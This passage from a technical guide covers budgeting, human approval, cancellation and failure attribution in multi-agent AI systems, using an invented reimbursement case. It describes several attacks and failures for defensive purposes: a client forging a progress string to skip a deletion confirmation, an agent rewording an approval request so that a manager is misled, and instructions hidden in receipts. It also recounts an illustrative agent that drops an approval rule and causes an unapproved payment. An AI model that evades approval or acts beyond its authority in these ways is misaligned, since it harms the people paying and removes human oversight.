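| *One Panel Does Not Fit All* | Clinical notes, Llama-3.1-70B | About 9 to 11 times for structured teams | Better |
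| *SensingAgents* | Activity recognition | 4 times | Better |

The team that Yang and Shi tested was at a disadvantage because its orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the tools another agent would use. A better design might need fewer tokens.

In the *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. The two groups had different tasks, so this doesn't show that multi-agent runs are cheaper. The multi-agent runs also took longest, and token counts don't measure time.

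Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 58% to 515% for teams and describe it as extra tokens. However, the percentages match the increase in turns, and all their designs had the same average token budget, so the percentages don't show how much more a team costs to run. Their figure of 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent can't be literal either, since an average trial used 4,800 tokens.

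The supplier can't take a multiplier for its own system from any of these figures. The same task can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, according to research cited in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*. Models' predictions of their own token use also tend to be too low, and correlate only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best). The supplier should measure a sample of real claims and look at the expensive ones as well as the average.

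### How the choice of model changes the bill

The top-level model influences how many agents a run has. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test on accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started 4.9 sub-agents per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B started 0.2 to 0.4. Models that delegated heavily did not show larger quality gains from a change of harness, and the paper attributes the heavy delegation to the models' preferences.

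The price of each token depends on which model a sub-agent uses. If the supplier runs its expense agent on a model that costs five times as much as the one in the earlier table, that agent costs €0.56 per claim. The total for all five agents is then €1.01 if the other four stay on the cheaper model, and €2.80 if they inherit the expensive one.

In Claude Code, the calling model can choose a model each time it starts a sub-agent, and this choice overrides the one in the sub-agent's definition. If neither names a model, Claude Code uses the one set in an environment variable or, if that is unset, the parent's model. An operator who wants a predictable bill can force almost all sub-agents onto one model with `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL` and `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE`.

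The cost of the same configuration can also depend on the type of account and the cloud it runs on. When the main conversation runs on Fable, the built-in sub-agent for exploring code runs on Opus for customers with a Claude subscription, but stays on Fable for those who connect through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

Saving money on sub-agents may hurt a team's performance more than saving on the orchestrator. In web-browsing tests by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse for all three model families. This arrangement also tends to cost more, because a team has several sub-agents and only one orchestrator. Centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

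### Who pays, and who can see the cost

| Connection | Who pays the model provider | What the caller can learn about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness | The operator of all the agents | The tokens that each agent used |
| MCP server | The server's operator | The price it charges, if any |
| A2A | The remote agent's operator | The price it charges, if any |
| MCP sampling (deprecated) | The caller | The tokens of every model call that the server requested |

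Within one harness, all agents draw on the same account. In Claude Code, sub-agents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so a large tree can use up the allowance that the root agent needs to finish.

Model Context Protocol now recommends that servers call models directly instead of using sampling. As servers make this change, their operators take over the model bill and may recover it through their prices. Because the operator then holds the account, we can infer that the caller can no longer measure this model use itself, though the protocol's list of changes doesn't mention this.

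The way the supplier charges also affects how it runs its agents. With a fixed price of €4 per claim, the supplier pays for retries, so it has a reason to avoid them, but also to use a cheaper model or skip a second fraud check. If it bills its costs plus a margin, it has less reason to save, and the employer has no independent count to compare with the bill. A fixed price suits the employer better as long as the contract specifies which checks every claim must have.

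The list of changes in MCP's July 2026 revision includes no cost or budget field. It does allow a tool's structured result to contain any JSON value, so the employer and the supplier can agree on a format of their own:

```
{"claim": "4711",
 "status": "paid",
 "usage": {"agents": 8,
           "model_tokens": 320000,
           "fraud_checks": 3,
           "price_eur": 4.00}}
```

The supplier needs figures from the vendor to fill this in, and the employer has to take both companies' word for them. But if the number of fraud checks rises from 3 to 81, the employer will at least have a reason to ask why.

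### Why a limit on each agent is not enough

A limit of 40,000 tokens per agent keeps the reimbursement run within 360,000 tokens only if it uses no more than nine agents and each runs once. The 3,905 sub-agents that OpenClaw's default settings permit could use 156 million tokens without any of them exceeding that limit. A retry may also start a new agent with its own 40,000-token limit.

To limit the total, the parent has to pay for its children out of its own budget. Let *B* be an agent's budget and *c* the cost of its own model and tool calls. Before it hands out shares *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on to its children, the harness checks that:

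*c* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … ≤ *B*

An agent with no children cannot spend more than its own budget. If every child's branch stays within its share, the parent's branch stays within its budget *B*, and the same argument applies at each level up to the root. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for trees of any shape. Retries come out of the same pool, so they cannot take the total over budget.

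The proof depends on the harness counting every cost. An agent can't be trusted to keep the count, because it could make a mistake or follow an instruction hidden in a receipt. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design for secure delegation in which the infrastructure tracks the budget and limits can only decrease from one agent to the next.

### Setting a budget for the whole tree

For the reimbursement, the companies could proceed as follows.

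1. **Set a total.** The supplier measures past claims and allows 300,000 tokens for its five agents, compared with the usual 200,000. It sets a separate limit of €3 for fraud checks, enough for six at €0.50 each, because it cannot count the vendor's tokens. The employer sets its own limit in euros for the whole claim.
2. **Give each branch a share.** The expense agent keeps 60,000 tokens, each receipt agent gets 60,000, and the payment agent gets 40,000. The remaining 20,000 are a reserve.
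3. **Reserve tokens before each call.** The harness subtracts the most that the call could use, then corrects the figure when the call ends.
4. **Refuse further work when a share is spent.** The agent reports what it has finished and what is missing.
5. **Raise an alert on the rate of spending.** A limit stops a run only after it has spent the money, while an alert can reach an engineer earlier.

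The third step matters when agents run in parallel. Suppose 50,000 tokens remain and three agents each check the balance before making a call that uses 40,000. All three see enough tokens and go ahead, and together they exceed the balance by 70,000. Yang and Shi avoid this with one ledger for the whole team, which reserves an amount before every call and records the actual use afterwards. Their ledger counts only output tokens because they wanted a fair comparison of designs. A ledger meant to control spending also has to count input, cached input and fees.

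Fixed shares can leave tokens unused in one branch while another runs out. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that can extend themselves, treats a child's budget as a loan. It refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan to the parent when the child is retired. If one receipt agent finishes early, the expense agent could lend that agent's unused tokens to another. The guarantee in *L3M* covers only one batch of loans at a time, so an operator who lends repeatedly should still track the total for the whole tree.

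The supplier should base alert thresholds on normal claims. If its agents usually use 200,000 tokens in five minutes, or 40,000 a minute, an alert at 120,000 a minute would catch a sudden increase. The supplier should also count fraud checks per claim, since failed requests may have no token count. A second alert should cover all claims together, because if a fault keeps submitting the same claim under new claim numbers, each copy gets a fresh budget and none exceeds it.

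A refusal in the middle of a task can create a new problem. The teams Yang and Shi tested often failed because they ran out of budget or did nothing. Their harness therefore blocks further tool calls when little budget is left and lets the agent use the rest to write to the customer. The supplier's reserve can serve the same purpose. If the money for fraud checks runs out after the second receipt agent, the expense agent should use the reserve to report that four receipts are unchecked, and the harness should withhold the payment.

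## Asking a person for approval and stopping a run

A harness may have to withhold a payment until a person approves it, even when plenty of budget is left. Suppose the employee submits a second claim, number 4720, for €1,900. The payment agent may pay at most €1,500 without the manager's approval. The manager works for the employer, so the request has to pass through the expense agent and the assistant to reach him.

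### How a request for approval travels up

The relay has four steps:

1. The payment agent returns a request for approval to the expense agent instead of a bank reference.
2. The supplier's server pauses the claim and sends the question to the employer's client, marked `input_required`.
3. The client obtains an answer and sends it to the supplier.
4. The expense agent calls the payment agent again, this time with the approval.

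If the claim runs as a plain MCP call, the progress string the client sends back may contain the total and the twelve verdicts, and a dishonest client could alter it. In an example from Körbächer, a client changes the step number to make a file-deleting tool skip the confirmation, and also substitutes a different file. MCP therefore requires servers to protect the string, for instance with an HMAC, whenever it influences permissions or business decisions. The string should also contain the caller's identity, a digest of the original request and a short expiry time. A client could still send the same valid string twice, so the supplier must record which approvals it has already used.

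With a short expiry, the supplier may have to process all twelve receipts again if the manager takes a day to answer. An MCP task suits a slow approval better because the supplier keeps the half-finished claim and can give the task a lifetime of several days.

A2A has a task state, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, for tasks that need approval to continue. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity software for agents, gives an example. An on-call engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout is slow. A specialist agent wants to restart a payment service, which needs approval, so it pauses its task in this state. The orchestrator then pauses its own task too, and the request reaches the engineer.

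A2A specifies how to pause and pass the request up, but leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. As of August 2026, there was no link between AGNTCY's approval rules and A2A's paused state, and no format for returning an approval. The employer and the supplier would have to build both.

### What can happen to the question on the way

The expense agent's model may reword the question. "Pay €1,900 to employee 2291, which is above the €1,500 limit" could become "Please confirm claim 4720 so that we can finish processing it". The manager might approve the second version without noticing that the claim exceeds the limit. To prevent this, each harness should copy the action as data and let the model add an explanation only in a separate field.

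Software that relays the question can also answer it. Under MCP, the client gathers the answer "from the user or other sources". In the Ruby example in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the client's code answers each question and repeats the call. The supplier's server receives a value such as `approved: true`, which looks the same whether it came from the manager, the employee or a program.

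If the wrong person gives the approval, it is most likely the employee. She is the assistant's user, so if the assistant simply shows the question to its user, she is asked to approve her own claim. Checking the caller's identity in the returned string doesn't help, because her assistant is the caller whoever answers.

The employer can avoid this by using the relay only to send the question. The manager approves in the employer's own system, which then issues a token for up to €1,900 for claim 4720. If a faulty relay had shown him €190, the token would allow only €190 and the bank would refuse the larger order.

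Finally, the question may get lost. An MCP server must not assume that a client will answer or retry. A lost question leaves the claim unpaid, which protects the employer's money, but the employee may wait for weeks without learning why. The supplier should set a deadline, after which the claim ends with a message that names the missing approval. Some clients can't ask a person questions, and Körbächer recommends that the server then refuse a destructive operation cleanly.

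A server may also keep asking, since MCP sets no limit on the number of rounds. Körbächer advises developers to stop after a fixed number. Once the manager has refused, the supplier should not send him the same question again.

### What the manager needs to see

The manager didn't start the claim, so he needs more context than the employee would.

AGNTCY's approval notice shows the calling agent, the called agent and the tool. From those three items, the manager could tell that the payment agent wants to use the bank's payment tool, but not how much it wants to pay or to whom. AGNTCY itself argues that an approver needs both the original objective and the specific action. For claim 4720, the request could look like this:

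```
Action        Pay €1,900.00 once to employee 2291, account ending 4417
Reason        travel-rule-7: payments above €1,500 need your approval
Acting agent  Payment agent (finance supplier)
Chain         Employee > assistant (employer) > expense agent (supplier)
Objective     "Please reimburse my Lisbon trip", 12 receipts
Checks        11 receipts clear; hotel bill for €940 uncertain
Undo          Agents cannot undo it; the bank must request a return
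If approved   One payment, by 18:00 on Friday
No answer     The claim stays unpaid and the employee gets a message
```

The employer's software should fill in the action from the same data it will put into the token, so the manager approves exactly what the bank will check. The software can verify the assistant's place in the chain from its own records, but it gets the names of the supplier's agents from the supplier.

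The line about whether the action can be undone shouldn't come from the tool's own description, which may be wrong. The employer can instead keep a list of actions it considers irreversible, which should include more than payments. For example, once a receipt agent has sent a hotel bill to the fraud-check vendor, no one can undo the disclosure.

The objective helps the manager judge the request, but it can't limit the payment. AGNTCY points out that the objective is free-form prose, so a service can't check a call against it. The approval therefore has to specify the action, the resource and the task.

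### Approval prompts in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a permission prompt takes a shorter path to the user because one harness runs all the sub-agents. When a background sub-agent needs permission for a tool call, the prompt appears in the main session with that sub-agent's name. If the user presses Esc, Claude Code denies the call and the sub-agent continues. A panel in the terminal shows nested sub-agents as a tree, so the user can see which agents are above the one that made the request.

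An agent can't approve a prompt for the user. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent treats a message from the agent that started it as normal direction for the task, but not as the user's approval of a pending prompt. If an expense agent wrote "the manager has approved this" to its sub-agent, the prompt would stay open.

A permission prompt covers only whether a tool call may run. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user other questions from every sub-agent except forks. A payment agent without that tool that reads "approval will follow if needed" can't ask the user whether approval is needed. It can only put the question in its report, which its parent might not pass on. A builder should tell sub-agents to end with such a question instead of guessing, and have the parent's harness check for it.

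The systems also differ in how much a single approval covers.

| Where the person approves | What the approval covers |
|---|---|
| Plain MCP call | The repeat of the call that raised the question |
| MCP task | One question, whose identifier the server may not use again in that task |
| A2A | Whatever the agent, the issuer of the credential or an extension defines; by default, no later messages on the same task |
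| Claude Code, for one call | That tool call |
| Claude Code, for the rest of the session | The whole session, including the main conversation |

The last row means that approval given to one sub-agent can also apply to others the user wasn't thinking about. If a user lets a receipt agent run a certain command for the rest of the session, the payment agent no longer needs to ask before running it. When a session's agents have different duties, approving each call separately is safer but produces more prompts.

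### Asking about fewer actions

The number of prompts matters because a manager who has just approved forty correct requests has little reason to read the next one closely. Suppose each claim involves twelve receipt files, three fraud checks and one payment. If every step needs approval, 50 claims a month produce 800 prompts. Asking only about payments reduces that to 50, and if one claim in ten exceeds €1,500, asking only about those payments reduces it to five. At 30 seconds each, 800 prompts would take almost seven hours, while the manager could spend five minutes on each of the five and finish in 25 minutes.

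The supplier and the employer have several ways to get from 800 prompts to five:

| Method | Who or what decides | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by risk class | A person, for listed actions | Irreversible or unusual actions | A list of tool names ignores amounts |
| Limit set in advance | Code, or the service that receives the call | Amounts, payees, number of payments | A plausible false claim can stay within the limit |
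| Automated review | A classifier | Actions that no simple rule describes | It allows some wrong actions and blocks some right ones |

AGNTCY's rules are an example of approval by risk class. An administrator writes rules that name tools and marks each rule as allowed, denied or in need of approval. The software checks the rule at every call, so a change can take effect on the next call. A rule that names only the payment tool would still produce 50 prompts a month, because it applies equally to payments of €12 and €1,900. Such rules also don't work between A2A agents yet, because an A2A message has no field that names the requested operation. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may do, since otherwise a caller could claim permissions it doesn't have.

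The token's €1,500 ceiling is set in advance, and the bank can enforce it without asking anyone. It leaves 45 payments a month without human review, worth up to €67,500 in total. The employer should therefore add a monthly limit and have someone review a random sample of the smaller claims.

A builder can also enforce a limit inside the harness. Claude Code can run a developer's script before each tool call, including calls by sub-agents. In Anthropic's example, a script blocks a database agent's queries unless they only read data, and the agent receives the reason for each refusal. For a rule about an amount, a script is better than a model because it always gives the same answer to the same call. But on macOS and Linux, a script without execute permission fails and blocks nothing, so the developer should test it with a call it should block.

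In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews sub-agents' reports (except those of members of agent teams) also checks each sub-agent's tool calls against the main conversation's block and allow rules. The classifier can cover cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but the operator needs to know how often it wrongly blocks or wrongly allows a call.

In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and a classifier misses one wrong payment in five and blocks one correct payment in a hundred. It blocks 4 wrong payments and about 10 correct ones, and lets 1 wrong payment through. A person who reviews the blocked payments has about 14 to read instead of 1,000. The supplier can estimate the real rates by running the classifier on old claims with known outcomes, including forgeries its agents missed. A classifier that reads the same convincing hotel bill as the receipt agent may make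 the same mistake.

The employer should test the manager's reviews as well. It can record how many requests he approves and how long he takes, and occasionally include a test claim that has a known error and won't trigger a real payment. If he approves the test claims, the approval step isn't preventing incorrect payments, and the employer should send him fewer requests or show him better evidence.

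For the reimbursement, the agents should be able to read receipts without asking. The fraud-check vendor should need approval only once, in the contract. The bank should enforce the €1,500 ceiling, and larger payments should go to the manager for approval. A person should also approve any change to the employee's bank account, whatever the amount of the payment.

### What a stop reaches inside one harness

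The manager may refuse the payment and want the whole run to end. Cascading cancellation means stopping an agent also stops every agent below it. A harness can do this for its own agents because it tracks which agent started which. The details vary, as OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* shows.

| Event in OpenClaw | What happens below |
|---|---|
| Stop aimed at one run | OpenClaw cancels that run's children and their descendants |
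| `/stop` in the chat | OpenClaw also clears the queued work |
| `chat.abort` without a run's identifier | The children continue |
| The parent finishes, pauses or times out | The children continue |
| The central process restarts | Unfinished children can resume, unless someone had stopped them explicitly |

A timeout or restart of the root agent therefore can't replace an explicit stop. Even an explicit stop doesn't end commands that an agent started with `background: true`. OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, and `/stop` shows how many children it stopped and how many it couldn't. If a conversation reset can't cancel every child, OpenClaw reports a failure and keeps the conversation so the operator can look for the children that are still running.

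If the model stops a sub-agent in Claude Code, a later message from the model can start it again, but if the user stops it, Claude Code refuses such messages until the user resumes it. An operator who wants a sub-agent to stay stopped should therefore stop it directly rather than ask the main agent to do so. The operator should also check for running shell commands, because a background sub-agent can leave one running after its turn ends.

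Developers who build their own harness may have to add all this themselves. Cloudflare's *sub agents* describes plain sub-agents and a separate "agents as tools" layer on top of them, which adds cancellation, cleanup and a register of runs. Chat applications also leave this work to the developer. When a user clicks stop in Slack, Slack ends the messages that are still appearing and notifies the app. According to Slack's *agent session stopped*, the app then has to end the work, clean up and change the session's status. The agents may keep running until it does.

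### What a cancel request promises between companies

Neither protocol guarantees that a remote agent will stop when asked. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server may still finish a task after acknowledging a request to cancel it, but the client is allowed to delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends that request. An employer that did so could miss that the payment went through. It should save the task ID and keep checking the status until the supplier reports a final one.

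For A2A, Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that after a cancellation, "if supported", the caller should expect no more updates on the task. This doesn't establish that the remote agent has stopped its model calls or its own sub-agents, so the caller has to ask the remote agent's operator whether they have stopped.

Each level of the hierarchy also has to pass a cancellation on to the next. The employer sends one cancellation request for the claim. The supplier's harness then has to stop its five agents and send the vendor a separate request for every open fraud check. It can cancel only checks that have a task ID, not those the vendor is handling as plain messages. If the supplier stops its receipt agents without contacting the vendor, the three fraud-check agents keep running and the vendor charges for them.

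Cancelling the run doesn't reverse a payment either. If the payment agent sent the order a second before the stop, the employee has the money and the parent's status is still "cancelled". Getting the money back requires a new action, which someone has to authorise, and it may fail. The order of the steps therefore matters when the employer wants to stop a claim:

1. Block the irreversible action. The employer asks the bank to refuse orders for claim 4720, and withdraws the token if the system allows it.
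2. Withdraw open requests for approval, and mark approvals that nobody has used yet as invalid. Otherwise the manager could approve a claim after the run has ended, and a delayed agent could use the approval.
3. Cancel the run from the top, and have each operator cancel the remote tasks that it started.
4. Keep checking until every task has a final status.
5. List the effects that have already occurred, such as payments and receipts sent to the vendor, and decide which of them to reverse.

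Cancelling first and blocking the payment afterwards would give the payment agent time to finish while the request passes through the levels.

### Testing what continues after a stop

To find out what their system does, the companies can run a test claim with synthetic receipts and a bank tool that records orders without moving money. The vendor should delay its answers by about a minute so there is time to stop the run halfway. For each test, the companies start a new run, stop it at one level, wait longer than the longest timeout and retry interval, and then compare the records of all four organisations.

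| Where to stop | What may continue | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, without a cancel request | All eight agents below it, and the payment | The supplier's task status and the bank's log |
| Assistant, with a cancel request | Any work that the supplier doesn't stop | The final task status and the supplier's list of agents |
| Expense agent | Fraud checks, background commands and an order already at the bank | The vendor's tasks, running processes and the bank's log |
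| One receipt agent | Its fraud check, and a replacement that the expense agent starts | The vendor's tasks and new agents in the trace |
| Payment agent | An order already at the bank, and a second attempt by the expense agent | The bank's log |
| One fraud-check agent | Retries by the receipt agent | The number of requests at the vendor |

Stopping an agent low in the hierarchy can create new work because its parent may treat the stop as a failure and try again. The harness should return the stop as a final result, like a non-retryable error.

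The companies should repeat the tests with the stop before, during and after the payment order, and once while the manager's approval is pending. They should also test each kind of stop that can happen in practice, including the user's stop button, a cancel request, a timeout, a killed process and a restart. For every test, they should record how long the last agent kept running after the stop, how many tokens it used in that time, and whether the employer's screen showed the run as ended while that agent was still running. An update to any of the products can change these results, so the companies should run the tests before each release.

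## Finding the cause and the responsible party after a failure

Suppose nobody stopped claim 4720. The bank paid the employee €1,900, and the manager, whose approval was required, learned of the payment from the monthly accounts. The bank had accepted an order without a token because it and the supplier had not yet agreed to refuse such orders. The employer now wants to know which agent made the mistake and which company is responsible for it.

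### Tracing the payment back to the first error

The investigator starts from the payment and works upwards:

1. Ask all four organisations to stop deleting records of the claim.
2. Describe the harmful action in one sentence, with the amount, the time and the rule it broke. Here, the bank paid €1,900 at 10:05 on 2 October without the approval that travel-rule-7 requires. "The claim went wrong" is too vague, and could send the investigator to the fraud checks, which had nothing to do with the approval.
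3. Go up the chain from the bank's log to the payment agent, the expense agent and the assistant.
4. At each level, compare the instruction the agent received with the one it sent.
5. Find the earliest message that contains the error and that no later agent repaired.
6. Test the finding by running that part of the claim again with a simulated bank tool.

For claim 4720, the comparison might look like this:

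| Where | Received | Sent | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's payment tool | An order for €1,900 | The payment | Carried out the order without checking for approval |
| Payment agent, level 2 | "Pay the employee €1,900. Approval will follow if needed." | An order for €1,900 | Acted on an instruction that was already wrong |
| Expense agent, level 1 | "Any payment above €1,500 needs the manager's approval." | "Pay the employee €1,900. Approval will follow if needed." | Introduced the error |
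| Assistant, level 0 | The employer's rule | The same rule, word for word | No error |

An investigator would blame the bank after reading only the first row, or the payment agent after reading only the first two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a failure with explaining it.

The finding in the third row follows a rule from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of long failed runs. If a recipient carries out an instruction that already contains the decisive error, the rule attributes the error to the instruction. It attributes the error to the recipient only if the recipient departed from the instruction or added its own mistake. Errors that an agent later repaired don't count.

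It can be hard to tell whether an agent repaired an error. In one of the collection's travel-planning runs, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but left the hotel total unchanged. Someone skimming the record would find a budget correction and might assume it had fixed the hotel error.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch an error, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it, so the missed check is the decisive step. If the supplier had told its payment agent to refuse any order above €1,500 without an approval reference, the decisive step under this rule would be the payment agent's instead of the expense agent's.

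The investigator should report both the error and the missed check, because they need different repairs. If the supplier only made sure that its task messages keep the rule, the payment agent would still act on the next faulty instruction.

For the rerun, the supplier could give the payment agent the weak instruction twenty times and the original rule twenty times. If the agent orders the payment in 18 of the first twenty runs and none of the second, the wording very probably caused the difference. The supplier needs to use the same model version and the same inputs. Even then, a rerun only shows what the agent tends to do and can't prove why it acted as it did on 2 October.

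If a company can't produce the messages for its level, the investigator should write "unknown" in that row rather than "no error". In this case, a missing task message from the expense agent to the payment agent would matter most. Without that message, the employer could show that it had sent the rule and that the bank had paid, but not which of the supplier's agents had lost the rule.

### Sorting failures by type

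Each investigation explains only one payment, so the supplier needs a common set of names for failures to tell whether the same fault keeps coming back. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a widely used list of 14 failure types in three groups.

| Group | Examples from the list | In the reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | The expense agent drops the approval rule |
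| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification | The payment agent doesn't ask whether approval is needed |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or incorrectly | Nobody checks for an approval reference before the payment |

The €1,900 payment fits all three groups. Each type describes what went wrong at one step, so an investigator should label the first error and the missed checks separately. If the supplier labels forty failures this way and finds missing checks in thirty, it knows to work on its checks, even if the first errors were all different.

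Models aren't yet reliable at choosing the labels. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a model with the list of types in its prompt chose the right one in 18% to 21% of cases. A more structured method raised this to between 42% and 46%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that operators derive their first list from their own system's records. For the supplier, "paid without approval reference" would be a more useful type than "incomplete verification".

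### How well a model can find the responsible agent

In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the record of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the step where the run went wrong. The best-known test is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and step in each. In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

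Current models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in October 2026. The table gives the models' highest scores on Who&When and on two newer collections, one of which is TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues.

| Collection | Average or typical run | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
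| Who&When, shorter runs | 9 steps | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Who&When, longer runs | 29 steps | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| TraceElephant | Full inputs and outputs, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The Who&When scores are less precise than they look. All the percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so one run changes the score on the longer runs by 3.6 points. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by one run on identifying the exact step.

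Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the faulty step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. In LongRCA Bench, always naming the role most often responsible in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, only about 11 percentage points below the best method. A supplier that tests such a tool on its own failures should compare it with the same kind of simple guess.

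An investigator may not need a model to find the exact step where a failure occurred. *DeFA* (2026) tested one simple method with three models, which found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When cases but came within three steps in 59% to 61%. A model can therefore suggest where to look first, as long as a person then reads the messages before and after that step.

Models may also have relevant information that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier identified the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14.3%. This method requires access to the model's internals and a set of failures with known causes, which few operators have.

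An investigator may not need a model to find where a rule was lost. If every task message must carry the identifier `travel-rule-7` and the rule's original text, a short program can find the first message in which either is missing or different. Using a model to attribute failures is more useful for mistakes with no fixed wording, such as a misread hotel bill.

### Longer and incomplete records

Accuracy falls with longer records, but not steadily. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods, all using the same model, on two collections of runs. The methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of Who&When runs but only 3% to 13% of the much longer runs in LongRCA Bench. The tasks also differed, so length explains only part of the gap, and how much is unknown.

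In LongRCA Bench, every method did best on the shortest group of runs. But the best method scored higher on the longest group (23.6%) than on the second longest (18.6%), and errors farther from the end of a run weren't consistently harder to find. Run length here means the number of recorded steps, which usually increases with the depth of the hierarchy, but the benchmark didn't test the effect of depth itself.

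The best method on LongRCA Bench works like the comparison for claim 4720. It picks out suspicious steps, retrieves the instruction that preceded each one, and checks whether that instruction already contained the error. In a smaller test, leaving out the earlier instructions lowered accuracy in identifying the exact step from 28.0% to 24.5%. That difference could be due to chance, since the test had only 200 runs and many contained no recorded handovers.

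With very long records, a model may settle on a plausible explanation before it has read enough. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens, against 2,400 in the shorter Who&When runs. The researchers asked models to challenge their diagnosis three times and look for evidence they had not read. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 is perfect, but reached only 0.479 when it was just asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved equally under both instructions. On short records, repeated questioning tended to make models abandon correct answers.

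Raj and colleagues, citing the evaluation organisation METR, report that investigators analysed more than 70,000 agent messages and files to reconstruct how an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. People can't read that many records in full, so an operator should store messages between agents in a format that software can search.

Missing inputs are a bigger problem for the employer than long records. Chen and colleagues found that when records contained only the agents' outputs, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 30% to 17%, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. They also estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because those records omit what the agents were told. An employer that receives only the supplier's results is in a similar position.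 If it can negotiate for only one more type of record, it should ask for the task messages.

Even people with the full record disagree about what caused a failure. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators who had independently studied the same run chose the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than twenty apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements, but some model answers marked wrong may still be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts that several steps can contribute to a failure, and scores the model's reasons and its account of what the agent should have done. Two companies with money at stake will probably disagree at least as often as these annotators did.

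*Who&When Pro* avoids part of this problem by creating failures with a known cause. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps a run only if the inserted error made it fail. The pipeline produced 12,326 failed runs, but they average only 7.5 steps. The supplier could use the same method on its own test claims, for instance by removing the approval rule from one message, and measure how often its investigators or its software find the change.

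### Who caused it, who could have prevented it and who must answer

The investigation identifies the expense agent's message as the cause. An agent can't pay compensation, so the employer must trace the agent to an organisation. The organisation that caused a loss isn't always the only one that could have prevented it.

| Organisation | Did it cause the payment? | Could it have prevented it? | To whom does it answer? |
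|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | No, its assistant passed on the rule | Yes, by insisting on a token with a €1,500 ceiling | Its employee and its auditors |
| Finance supplier | Yes, its expense agent weakened the rule and its payment agent placed the order | Yes, with a check in code before the order | The employer, under their contract |
| Fraud-check vendor | No | No, it never received the payment instruction | The supplier, for its verdicts only |
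| Bank | It carried out the order | Only if it had the ceiling or had agreed to require a token | Whoever holds the account, under the payment terms |

The second column can contain several names, which is normal. The employer's failure to require a token doesn't excuse the supplier, but it may affect how they share the loss.

How far an organisation could have prevented a failure depends on what it controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation may govern all the agents, several may work under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The supplier's five agents are an example of the first, and the whole reimbursement of the second. The supplier can change its own agents immediately, but has to negotiate with the vendor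 to change the other three. If the vendor's agents began to call unknown agents on the internet, no contract in the chain would cover those unknown agents.

A company blamed for a failure also needs a way to dispute that blame. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. For claim 4720, the supplier should be able to see the employer's evidence and produce its own copy of the incoming task message. If the rule was already damaged when it arrived, the first error would be traced to the employer's assistant instead. Signed records of the handover would show whose copy is genuine.

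### What the law requires

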